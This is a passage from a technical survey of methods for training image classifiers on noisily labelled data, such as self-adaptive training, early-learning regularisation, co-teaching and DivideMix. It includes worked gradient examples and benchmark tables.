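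Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in the extended version of *Self-Adaptive Training*, proved that, in linear regression, predictions and targets converge to each other if the learning rate is low enough. The proof does not establish whether they converge to the right answer.

### What self-adaptive training recovered

With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, about 60% of the training labels were correct at the start. By the end, the most likely class in the target was correct for 94.6% of the images, compared with 81.1% on ImageNet at the same noise rate. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.5% to 71.5% with a 50-layer ResNet and from 70.2% to 73.5% with a 101-layer ResNet. With the original labels, the 50-layer network gained 0.4 points.

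Huang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. The table gives test accuracy with symmetric noise.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.6% | 78.6% | 71.4% | 38.7% |
| Without example weights | 92.5% | 78.1% | 69.5% | 36.8% |
| Without the moving average | 72.0% | 28.2% | 50.9% | 11.6% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the moving average. The weights add at most two points.

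The method adds almost no computation, but it has to store a probability for every class for each training image. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, this takes about 4.5 GB. The method can also do worse than ordinary training when the network is very small, roughly a tenth the size of a standard 18-layer ResNet, because its predictions are too poor to correct the labels.

### Early-learning regularisation

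Early-learning regularisation (ELR), the method of Liu and colleagues, leaves the given label y in the cross-entropy term and adds a second term that rewards agreement with the average t:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × log(1 − Σ p_c t_c)

The sum is large when the prediction p and the average favour the same class, which makes the logarithm strongly negative. The gradient for the score of class c is

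p_c − y_c + λ g_c, where g_c = p_c × (S − t_c) / (1 − S) and S = Σ p_k t_k.

If t_c is larger than S, g_c is negative and training raises the score for class c. Early in training, t usually has its largest entry at the true class, so the term pushes the prediction towards that class regardless of the label.

The deer labelled "horse" has predictions of 0.2 for horse, 0.7 for deer and 0.1 for dog. If its running averages for these classes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, then S = 0.59. The table uses λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10.

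| Part of the gradient | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ELR term, 3g | 0.72 | −1.08 | 0.36 |
| Total | −0.08 | −0.38 | 0.46 |

The ELR term cancels nearly all of the push towards "horse" and reverses the push away from "deer".

The ELR term also keeps correctly labelled examples influential. For a picture of a deer labelled "deer" that the network predicts with a probability of 0.98, the cross-entropy gradient is only −0.02. If the running average is 0.9 for deer and 0.05 for each other class, the ELR term adds −0.43, making the total gradient over 20 times as large. The division by 1 − S, which comes from the logarithm, keeps this gradient from fading as the network becomes confident.

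An apparently simpler choice is to add λ times the cross-entropy between the average and the prediction. Up to a constant factor, this is soft bootstrapping with the average in place of the current prediction and w = λ/(1 + λ). Its gradient is (p − y) + λ(p − t). For the correctly labelled deer, the second term is 3 × (0.98 − 0.9) = 0.24, which lowers the deer score because the average lags behind the prediction. Liu and colleagues tried this loss and found that a larger λ delayed memorisation without preventing it. This is probably because t follows p, so the two can stop changing only where they are equal, and there the gradient is zero only if p = y.

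ELR can hold a prediction against its label indefinitely. Consider again a single picture, two classes and a network that can set the picture's probabilities freely, and let t equal p. The gradient for deer, when the label is "horse", becomes

p_deer + λ(1 − 2 p_deer)/2.

At λ = 3, this is negative when p_deer is above 0.75, so training raises p_deer further. Below 0.75, training moves the prediction toward the label. For λ of 2 or less, there is no such threshold, and the prediction always moves to the label eventually. Liu and colleagues nonetheless used λ = 1 for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where similar pictures and limited training time probably kept the network from fitting wrong labels. Confident mistakes on correctly labelled pictures can also persist, as they can with hard bootstrapping at a weight above 1/2.

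### The theorem on early learning and memorisation

Liu and colleagues based ELR on a theorem about a linear classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The n points lie in d dimensions and form two Gaussian clusters, centred at v and −v, where v has length 1. The spread σ in each direction is below a constant that depends on the noise.
- Each label is replaced with probability Δ by a random choice between the two classes, so a share Δ/2 of the labels is wrong.
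- Both n and d grow without limit, with d/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. For 1,000 points with 20% wrong labels, this means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions.
- Gradient descent starts from random parameters and uses a fixed step size η below 1.

With probability approaching one, training then passes through two stages. For a number of steps at least proportional to 1/η, the updates point substantially in the direction v that separates the true classes, and accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to over 99.99%. Meanwhile, the gradient contributions of the correctly labelled points shrink and those of the mislabelled points grow. If training continues forever, the classifier fits every given label, including the wrong ones.

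Memorisation is possible because there are almost as many dimensions as points, so there are enough directions unrelated to v for a flat boundary to separate even the noisy labels. The formal proof assumes Δ is at most 1/2, but Liu and colleagues note that it extends to any Δ bounded away from 1.

The theorem explains why a correction should come from early predictions, but it does not show that ELR works, and Liu and colleagues leave the analysis of their regulariser open. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) finds two similar stages of training in a two-layer convolutional network. Like the theorem, this result covers only random label errors.

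### Results with early-learning regularisation

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a 34-layer ResNet, taking the ELR figures from Liu and colleagues' paper.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy, stopped early | ELR | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
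| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.6% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 17.3% | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 46.2% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

Both methods far outperform early stopping. When Liu and colleagues reran fixed-weight bootstrapping, it reached only 54.1% in the second row. The large gains under asymmetric noise make sense because 60% of the labels in each affected class are still correct, so early predictions tend to favour the true class.

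Small differences between ELR and self-adaptive training mean little because the batch sizes and numbers of epochs differed. The ELR figures also depend on the learning-rate schedule, which repeatedly lowered the rate and raised it again. With a schedule that only lowered the rate, ELR scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, almost seven points lower, though the other rows changed by no more than 2.3 points.

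Liu and colleagues also built a stronger version, ELR+, which adds mixup and trains two networks, each using a running average of the other's predictions as its target. Those predictions come from a copy of the other network whose parameters are a running average of that network's parameters. The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

| Version | One network | Two networks |
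|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Averaged parameters | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| Mixup | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| Both | 87.2% | 88.6% |

Of the additions, mixup helped most. At 40% noise, all of them together raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 93.7%. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, ELR reached 72.9% and ELR+ 74.8%, against 69.1% for cross-entropy. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.1 hours for ELR and 2.3 hours for ELR+ on one V100 graphics card.

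Averaging a network's parameters does not by itself prevent memorisation of wrong labels. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), a network with averaged parameters was trained on CIFAR images with about 40% human label errors. Its accuracy peaked at 65.2%, then declined when the learning rate fell, ending at 55.5%.

### Choosing the momentum and the starting epoch

Huang and colleagues varied both settings on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise.

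| Momentum, starting at epoch 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 84.4% |

| Starting epoch, momentum 0.9 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 88.8% |

At a momentum of 0.99, a target takes 69 updates to change class even if the network is certain, which gives the network time to memorise the label. At 0.6 it takes only two, so a couple of bad predictions can overturn a correct label. If averaging starts too early, the target stores predictions from a network that has learned little, but after too long a delay the network's predictions are just the labels it has memorised.

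Huang and colleagues call the method insensitive to these settings, but their other results support this less well. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, starting at epoch 40 instead of 60 cut accuracy from 78.6% to 68.3%, while waiting until epoch 80 made no difference. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, it was the later start that hurt, lowering accuracy from 71.4% to 67.3%. The extended paper recommends tying the starting epoch to the point where overfitting begins, which depends on the training setup. Without random cropping and flipping, the network overfitted sooner, and they started at epoch 25 with a momentum of 0.7.

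ELR doesn't need a set epoch at which to start correcting, because its averages begin at zero, where the extra term has no effect. After five epochs, the entries of an average add up to 0.83 at a momentum of 0.7 and to 0.41 at 0.9, so the momentum also determines how gradually the correction takes effect. With no averaging (μ = 0), the term acts at full strength on the first, nearly random predictions. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 38% in this case on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise.

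### Random labels and rare classes

Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, describe the momentum μ in self-adaptive training as a scale from ordinary training (μ = 1), where the targets never change, to early stopping (μ = 0), where each target equals the current prediction and training stops.

They then gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label. Ordinary networks can fit such labels perfectly, even though the labels contain no pattern. With self-adaptive training, nearly every target became maximally uncertain, at about 10% for each class, and accuracy on the training labels was 10.2%, which is about chance.

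The same behaviour harms rare classes. Chiu and colleagues trained a network on 4,500 airplanes and a smaller number of automobiles, all correctly labelled. Self-adaptive training matched ordinary training until epoch 60, when the targets began to move. Accuracy on automobiles then declined, and the drop was drastic when airplanes outnumbered them by 24 or 99 to one. At 99 to one, the training set had only about 45 automobiles, which made it hard to distinguish from a set of airplanes with 1% of the labels wrong. If the network still classifies most of the automobiles as airplanes at epoch 60, the updates turn their correct labels into wrong ones. When classes are unequal, it helps to check the accuracy on each rare class before the targets start to move.

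Chiu and colleagues also tried to improve the example weights. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the best weight is proportional to the probability that an example is not noise. A neural network's confidence is often too high, so they added mixup, which makes it more realistic, and updated an image's target only when that image made up more than 90% of a blend. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 89.2% for self-adaptive training alone.

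Part of that gain comes from a larger network. Chiu and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, but the comparison figures match those that Huang and colleagues reported for a 34-layer ResNet, which has far fewer parameters. With a similar Wide ResNet, Huang and colleagues reached 89.4% in the same setting. They also reached 44.2% on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, where the version with mixup reached 39.0%.

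## Selecting examples by small loss with two networks

Small-loss selection trains the network only on the examples with the lowest current loss. It never changes a label, so it avoids the false corrections that the methods described so far can make. Confirmation bias is still possible, because the network's own mistakes affect which examples it learns from. Co-teaching reduces this bias by training two networks that choose examples for each other.

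### One network choosing its own examples

The simplest version, known as self-paced learning, trains on every example whose loss is at or below a threshold λ. Suppose λ = 1 and the network gives the deer labelled "horse" a probability of 0.4 for horse. The loss is 0.92, so the program accepts the example. If a training step on that label raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, which makes the program more likely to accept the example again.

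The opposite mistake also persists. The network gives the correctly labelled picture of the doe a probability of 0.2 for deer, so the picture has a loss of 1.61 and stays out of training. Only training on other pictures can lower its loss.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, used an extra network to weight each example. In the version that needs no clean labels, this network imitates a formula with two settings, λ_1 and λ_2. The weight is 1 for losses up to λ_1, falls linearly to 0 at λ_1 + λ_2, and stays at 0 for larger losses. With λ_1 = 0.5 and λ_2 = 1, a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues show that, for fixed settings, this weighting amounts to minimising a capped version of the loss. In this example, the capped loss levels off at 1.0 once the original loss reaches 1.5, so a label with a loss above 1.5 has no effect on the gradient.

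The other version learns the weights from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with known true labels. The extra network learns to predict whether a label is correct. Its inputs are the loss, the difference between the loss and a running average of recent losses, the given label and the stage of training. Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on a 101-layer ResNet trained on data with 40% of the labels replaced at random.

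| Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 69% | 45% |
| Self-paced threshold | 85% | 55% |
| Formula | 77% | 56% |
| Learned from clean CIFAR-10 labels | 89% | 68% |

The learned weights gave the largest gain on CIFAR-100, although they came from a dataset with different classes. Without clean labels, the formula did not clearly improve on a plain threshold.

### Training only on disagreements

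Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, proposed a method that selects training examples without using their labels. Decoupling starts two networks from different random parameters and trains them only on the examples for which they predict different classes. They reasoned that late in ordinary training, most of the remaining large gradients come from wrong labels. Whether the two networks predict different classes for a picture does not depend directly on its label, so the share of wrong labels among the selected examples should stay near the noise rate instead of rising.

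They tested this on 13,233 photographs of faces, with gender labels that an online service had guessed from people's names. At the end of training, one of the two networks averaged 92.2% accuracy over men and women, compared with 89.2% for soft bootstrapping and 88.9% for both hard bootstrapping and ordinary training.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also analysed the method for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier with two classes. If each label is wrong with probability μ, the expected number of updates is at most

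3(4K + 1) × |v|² / (1 − 2μ)²,

where K is the length of the longer of the two starting parameter vectors and v is a vector that separates the true classes with a margin of at least 1. Training therefore settles down even when 40% of the labels are wrong, though the bound is then 25 times as large as without noise.

The method may settle on a poor classifier because it never corrects a mistake that both networks make. Two random classifiers are both wrong on a quarter of the examples on average. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a dataset on which these shared mistakes keep the error above 1/8 with high probability, even without label noise. They recommend starting with ordinary training, which they used for the first 5,000 of the 30,000 steps in the face experiment.

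### Co-teaching step by step

Decoupling does nothing to avoid wrong labels, and a single network with small-loss selection reinforces the ones it accepts. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, combined two networks with small-loss selection. The networks, A and B, have the same architecture but different random starting parameters. For each batch of 128 examples, the program does the following:

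1. It passes the whole batch through both networks and calculates two losses for every example.
2. It selects a fraction R of the batch with the lowest losses under A, and separately the same fraction with the lowest losses under B.
3. It trains A on the examples selected with B's losses, and B on those selected with A's losses.

R starts at 1, because the networks fit few wrong labels at first, and then falls. After n epochs it is

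R = 1 − τ × min(n/10, 1),

where τ is the noise rate. If half of the labels are wrong, τ = 0.5 and the program keeps all 128 examples at the start, 96 after five epochs and 64 from the tenth epoch onwards. The speed of this decline matters little. On MNIST with 45% of the labels wrong, Han and colleagues tried nine schedules, and eight of them led to accuracies between 87.3% and 88.4%.

The exchange in step 3 breaks the loop described above. Suppose A gives the deer labelled "horse" a probability of 0.6 for horse, while B gives it 0.1. B trains on the example because its loss is low under A, but A does not train on it because its loss is high under B, so A's mistake does not directly strengthen itself. If each network selected an independent random tenth of the wrong labels, only 1% of the wrong labels would pass both selections.

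This protection is only partial. B still trains towards "horse", and if that happens often enough, its loss on the example will fall until A trains on it too. The two networks' errors are also not independent. If many deer are labelled "horse", both networks are likely to learn the same false rule, and exchanging examples then does not help.

### Accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Han and colleagues used a nine-layer network and two types of label noise. Their symmetric noise excludes the true class from the random draw, so 50% noise means half of the labels are wrong. Pair noise changes a share of the labels in each class to the next class in the list. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs. The "one network" column gives results for the self-paced version of MentorNet, which selects examples by small loss without using clean labels.

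| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Hard bootstrapping | Decoupling | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
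| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 47.0% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 32.1% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from small-loss selection, and the second network adds about half a point to three points. Its largest gain is over 14 points, under pair noise on CIFAR-10.

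With 20% symmetric noise, the loss correction of Patrini and colleagues, which uses an estimated transition matrix, outperformed Co-teaching, with 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% on CIFAR-100. Under pair noise, its accuracy fell to 6.6% and 1.6%.

### How many of the selected labels are correct

Label precision is the share of selected examples whose given label is correct. Han and colleagues plot it for each epoch. On MNIST with symmetric noise, co-teaching and the single network had equal label precision, but co-teaching had higher test accuracy. Under pair noise, co-teaching had higher label precision. Decoupling had no higher label precision than using every example, as expected, because its selection rule ignores the labels.

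In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) measured the precision of co-teaching and of their own selection method. Their method trains one network on all the data, averages each example's loss over the epochs, and selects the examples with the lowest averages in each labelled class. It then trains on those examples. Averaging helps because an example's loss fluctuates a lot from one epoch to the next.

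Their uniform noise replaces labels at random, and the new label can be the true class. Their structured noise follows Patrini and colleagues in changing labels to specific other classes, such as deer to horse, and affects five of the ten classes. The second column follows from these definitions.

| Dataset and noise | Correct before selection | Co-teaching | Average loss, by class |
|---|---|---|---|
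| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 55% | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 90% | 19% | 32.7% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, structured 40% | 80% | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 60% | 81.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | 21% | 33.4% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 60% | 65.2% | 69.7% |

In the bottom row, co-teaching selected correct labels only slightly more often than a random draw would. This probably explains why it gained so little accuracy under pair noise on CIFAR-100. In the row above, averaging the losses of a single network nearly doubled the precision, so selection can also be made more reliable without exchanging examples between two networks.

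### Co-teaching+ and the convergence of the two networks

The two networks in co-teaching train on nearly the same examples, so their predictions become more alike. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the difference between the outputs of two small networks on MNIST. The difference shrank steadily under co-teaching, while the outputs remained different under Decoupling. Once the networks agree, each receives the examples it would have chosen for itself, and the protection against confirmation bias disappears.

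Co-teaching+ therefore adds the disagreement rule of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz. The program first keeps only the examples in each batch for which the two networks predict different classes. It then selects the examples with the lowest losses among these and exchanges them between the networks as before. On most image datasets, training starts with ordinary co-teaching, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

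On Tiny-ImageNet, co-teaching+ improved on co-teaching's accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2% with 50% symmetric noise and from 45.6% to 47.7% with 20% symmetric noise. With 45% pair noise, it was slightly less accurate than co-teaching, at 26.5% compared with 27.4%.

Later comparisons were less favourable to co-teaching+. When Gui and colleagues reran both methods, it did better in 12 of 13 settings on CIFAR-10 but worse in all eight on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that two networks usually agree on easy, correctly labelled pictures, so the disagreement rule removes the examples whose labels are easiest to verify. The remaining pictures are difficult for at least one network, so a low loss is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. More pictures are difficult in this way when there are 100 classes.

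JoCoR (Wei et al., 2020) instead trains two networks with a joint loss that rewards agreement between them. In Gui and colleagues' tests, its selections were more precise than co-teaching's in 20 of 21 settings, and its final accuracy was higher than that of co-teaching+ in all eight CIFAR-100 settings. The two networks can therefore select examples well without being kept different, although convergence removes the benefit of exchanging examples.

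### Conditions under which small-loss selection works

Gui and colleagues also proved conditions under which correct labels have lower losses than incorrect ones. They assume that label errors depend only on the true class, as described by the transition matrix T. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce an ideal network whose predictions match the label frequencies, so for a picture of true class i it would give class j the probability T_ij.

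Suppose annotators swap the labels on 40% of cat and dog pictures. The ideal network gives every picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and the reverse for every picture of a cat. Among the examples labelled "dog", the real dogs have a loss of −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and the mislabelled cats a loss of −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so selecting the examples with low loss keeps the dogs. If annotators swap 60% of the labels, the mislabelled cats have the lower loss and are selected instead.

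The general condition is that each diagonal entry T_ii is larger than every other entry in its row and in its column. For example, "dog" must be the most common label for dogs, and dogs must be more likely than any other class to get the label "dog". The result compares only examples with the same given label.

Losses on different labels may not be comparable. Suppose 45% of deer are labelled "horse", and only 40% of cats are labelled correctly, with the rest split equally between "dog" and "frog". This satisfies the condition, but a correctly labelled cat has a loss of 0.92, while a deer labelled "horse" has a loss of 0.80. If all examples were ranked together, the mislabelled deer would be selected before the correctly labelled cat. Selecting within each labelled class avoids this error and probably accounts for much of the gain under structured noise in the precision table.

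A real network only approximates the ideal one. Gui and colleagues proved that a correct label still has the lower loss if every predicted probability is within

(T_jj − T_ij) / 2

of its ideal value, where j is the given label and i is the true class of the mislabelled example. In Han and colleagues' experiments with ten classes, this margin is (0.5 − 0.056)/2 = 0.22 for 50% symmetric noise and (0.55 − 0.45)/2 = 0.05 for 45% pair noise. Pair noise therefore requires much more accurate predictions, even though fewer labels are wrong.

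Memorisation moves the network away from the ideal one, but training on more data brings it closer. Gui and colleagues trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the training set grew, the gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels widened, and precision rose.

The proof does not cover instance-dependent noise, and in its idealised setting all correctly labelled deer have the same loss. It therefore does not guarantee that selection will keep an unusual deer such as the doe.

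### Estimating the noise rate

Co-teaching needs the noise rate τ to decide how many examples to keep. Han and colleagues used the true rate in their main experiments and suggested estimating it from a validation set when it is unknown. They also tested wrong values of τ on MNIST.

| Noise | Half the true rate | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 94.9% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
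| Symmetric 50% | 75.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| Pair 45% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Setting τ below the true noise rate forces the program to accept wrong labels. A moderate overestimate worked better than the true rate, partly because the program selects examples within each batch. With 50% noise, a batch of 128 has 64 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. If the program always kept 64 examples, it would accept about two wrong labels per batch on average, even if it ranked the examples perfectly. At 1.25 times the true rate, it keeps only 48 examples, and batches with fewer than 48 correct labels are very rare.

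Dropping too many examples leaves too little to learn from, which probably explains the fall in the last column. MNIST is an easy dataset, so it may require fewer examples than a dataset of photographs would.

Because the estimated noise rate τ is uncertain, Yu and colleagues discard more examples as training continues. After the tenth epoch, the discarded share rises slowly from τ towards 2τ at the end of the schedule. With an estimate of 30%, the program would keep 70% of the examples at the tenth epoch and 40% by the end. The schedule cannot be used unchanged for noise rates of 50% or more, because it would end up discarding every example.

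### Discarded, difficult and rare examples

When half of the labels are wrong, co-teaching trains each network on only half of every batch, although the network could still learn what the classes look like from the discarded images. Cordeiro and Carneiro argue that selection methods perform worse than the best combined methods because they discard these images. When Gui and colleagues used their discarded CIFAR-10 examples as unlabelled images, final accuracy at 70% uniform noise rose from 82.1% to 91.3%.

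The waste is greatest when the selection is also imprecise. In Gui and colleagues' experiments with 40% structured noise on CIFAR-10, co-teaching reached 80.6% accuracy at its best epoch and finished at 77.8%. Ordinary training reached 86.6% at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, so stopping it early would have worked better than co-teaching.

Averaging losses over epochs does not help a difficult picture, such as the one of the doe, if its loss is consistently high. Training only on pictures the two networks disagree about helps a little, because it removes the easy pictures that would otherwise fill the selection. The doe picture's loss is then compared only with those of other difficult pictures, but it still has to be among the lower ones for the picture to be selected.

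Rare classes are also at risk, as Chiu and colleagues found with self-adaptive training. If 1% of the pictures show automobiles, a batch of 128 contains one or two. At τ = 0.2 the program discards about 25 examples from each batch, which can include every automobile. The networks then never learn the class, so its losses stay high.

Selecting examples within each labelled class guarantees every class a share of the training set. Gui and colleagues also adjust the number selected from each class towards the true class proportions, so that classes with many wrong labels do not shrink too far. This requires a noise rate for every class, which is harder to estimate than a single overall rate. Suppose there are 99 airplanes for every automobile, and annotators label 1% of the airplanes "automobile". About half of the pictures labelled "automobile" are then airplanes, although only about 1% of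 all labels are wrong. Applying the overall rate to this class would remove only about 1% of its pictures and keep nearly all of those airplanes.

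## DivideMix and the treatment of suspect labels as missing

Co-teaching discards a picture along with its suspect label, although only the label is in doubt. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) drops the label and keeps the picture, so a deer labelled "horse" becomes an unlabelled picture.

Dropping labels leaves some pictures labeled and others unlabeled. Semi-supervised learning is meant for this situation, and DivideMix uses one of its methods, MixMatch, modified to allow for errors among the labels it keeps. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) calls this combination the mainstream pipeline for noisy labels. In their survey, Li and Zhu rate methods based on semi-supervised learning above the alternatives.

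### Learning from unlabelled pictures with MixMatch

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) trains the network on a guessed label for every unlabelled picture. The method makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of the picture, averages the network's predictions for them and makes the average more confident. It then trains the network to give that answer for both copies. The method assumes that cropping a picture does not change its class and, as Grandvalet and Bengio assumed, that the classes overlap little.

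With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, MixMatch had an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 36.0% for the next best method. With 4,000 labels its error rate was 6.2%, while ordinary training on all 50,000 labels gave 4.2%. If a program can find a few thousand correct labels in a noisy dataset, dropping the other labels should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

However, Berthelot and colleagues' labels were all correct, whereas selection by loss keeps some wrong ones. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) found that keeping only the lowest-loss examples gave the cleanest but least informative training sets. DivideMix avoids part of this problem because it keeps the difficult pictures in training without their labels.

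### Dividing the dataset

DivideMix trains two networks, A and B, from different random parameters. Both start with a warm-up on all the given labels, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. In every later epoch, the program does the following:

1. It records the cross-entropy of every training picture under each network and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to each network's losses.
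2. For each picture, it calculates the clean probability c, which is the probability that the loss came from the Gaussian with the smaller mean.
3. It keeps the label if c is at least 0.5 and drops it otherwise.
4. It trains A on the division made with B's losses, then B on the division made with A's losses.

Step 2 uses the same calculation as Arazo and colleagues, but with Gaussian densities instead of beta densities. Arazo and colleagues got better results with beta distributions, but Li, Socher and Hoi found that the beta mixture often came out too flat and failed under asymmetric noise. The two findings are compatible because the earlier comparison used symmetric noise.

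The exchange in step 4 serves the same purpose as in co-teaching.

### Refined labels and guessed labels

DivideMix does not fully trust the labels it keeps. It replaces each with a refined label:

refined label = c × given label + (1 − c) × prediction

The prediction comes from the network being trained, averaged over two randomly augmented copies of the image, while c comes from the other network. The resulting target is the soft bootstrapping target with a separate weight, w = 1 − c, for each example. Arazo and colleagues' dynamic soft bootstrapping used the same formula but took both the weight and the prediction from a single network.

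Since the program keeps a label only if c is at least 0.5, w is never above one half. Refinement can therefore reduce the given class's share of a kept label, but that share remains the largest, apart from exact ties. DivideMix drops the label in the cases where the prediction would override it under bootstrapping.

When DivideMix drops a label, it averages four predictions for the image, one from each of its two networks on each of two copies. Li, Socher and Hoi call this co-guessing.

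DivideMix then sharpens both kinds of target by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. It uses T = 0.5, so it squares the probabilities. A lower T gives a more confident target, the reverse of Reed and colleagues' convention.

### A label kept for one network and dropped for the other

This example returns to the deer labelled "horse" and uses invented numbers. For both networks, the largest loss is 4.0, and every loss is divided by it. The resulting losses have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for correct labels, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for wrong labels. 60% of the examples have correct labels.

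For the picture, network A outputs probabilities of 0.2 for horse, 0.7 for deer and 0.1 for dog, and network B outputs 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The losses on the label "horse" are 1.609 and 1.050, which become 0.40 and 0.26 after the division. The clean probability is 0.03 from A's loss and 0.62 from B's. Each network is trained using the other's clean probability, so the program keeps the label when it trains A and drops it when it trains B.

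| Target | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A: 0.62 × label + 0.38 × A's prediction | 0.696 | 0.266 | 0.038 |
| For A, after sharpening | 0.870 | 0.127 | 0.003 |
| For B: average of both predictions | 0.275 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| For B, after sharpening | 0.159 | 0.820 | 0.021 |

A still trains towards the wrong label. Its gradient for the horse score is 0.2 − 0.87 = −0.67, compared with −0.80 under ordinary cross-entropy. Without sharpening it would be −0.50, so sharpening undoes more than half of the refinement. B trains towards "deer". Once B's probability for horse falls to 0.2, the clean probability that A receives falls to 0.03, and the program drops the label for A as well.

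The exchange cannot help when both networks make the same mistake. If both give the correctly labelled doe a probability of 0.7 for horse and 0.2 for deer, DivideMix drops her label for both networks, and the sharpened guess is 0.91 for horse. DivideMix then trains both networks towards horse, whereas small-loss selection would have left her out of training.

### Mixing and the three-part loss

Before computing the loss, the program blends each picture and its target with another one from the same batch, as in mixup. The batch contains equal numbers of pictures with kept and dropped labels, and the partner can come from either group. The first picture always gets the larger share of the blend, on average 64% in the CIFAR experiments. Each blend therefore clearly belongs to one of the two groups, which matters because the loss treats them differently:

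loss = cross-entropy on the kept group + λ_u × squared error on the dropped group + prior term

The squared error is Σ (q_c − p_c)², where q is the guessed label and p the prediction. Ignoring the blending, it is 0.12 for network B in the example. Berthelot and colleagues chose it because it never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a bad guess does less damage. The prior term is the one Tanaka and colleagues used to prevent collapse to a single class. Here it assumes equal shares for all classes and has a weight of 1.

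After training, DivideMix classifies new pictures by averaging the predictions of both networks.

### The confidence penalty for asymmetric noise

The division fails if the warm-up leaves nearly all the losses close to zero, as happened on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. Within ten epochs of ordinary training, the network had fitted many of the wrong labels and was making overconfident predictions, so the Gaussian mixture could not separate the losses of correctly and incorrectly labeled examples.

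Li, Socher and Hoi's remedy is to reward uncertainty during the warm-up. They subtract the entropy H of the prediction from the loss:

warm-up loss = cross-entropy − H

DivideMix's warm-up penalty pushes the network to become less confident, including about wrong labels that it has started to memorise. Soft bootstrapping does the opposite, because its loss includes the prediction entropy H with a positive weight.

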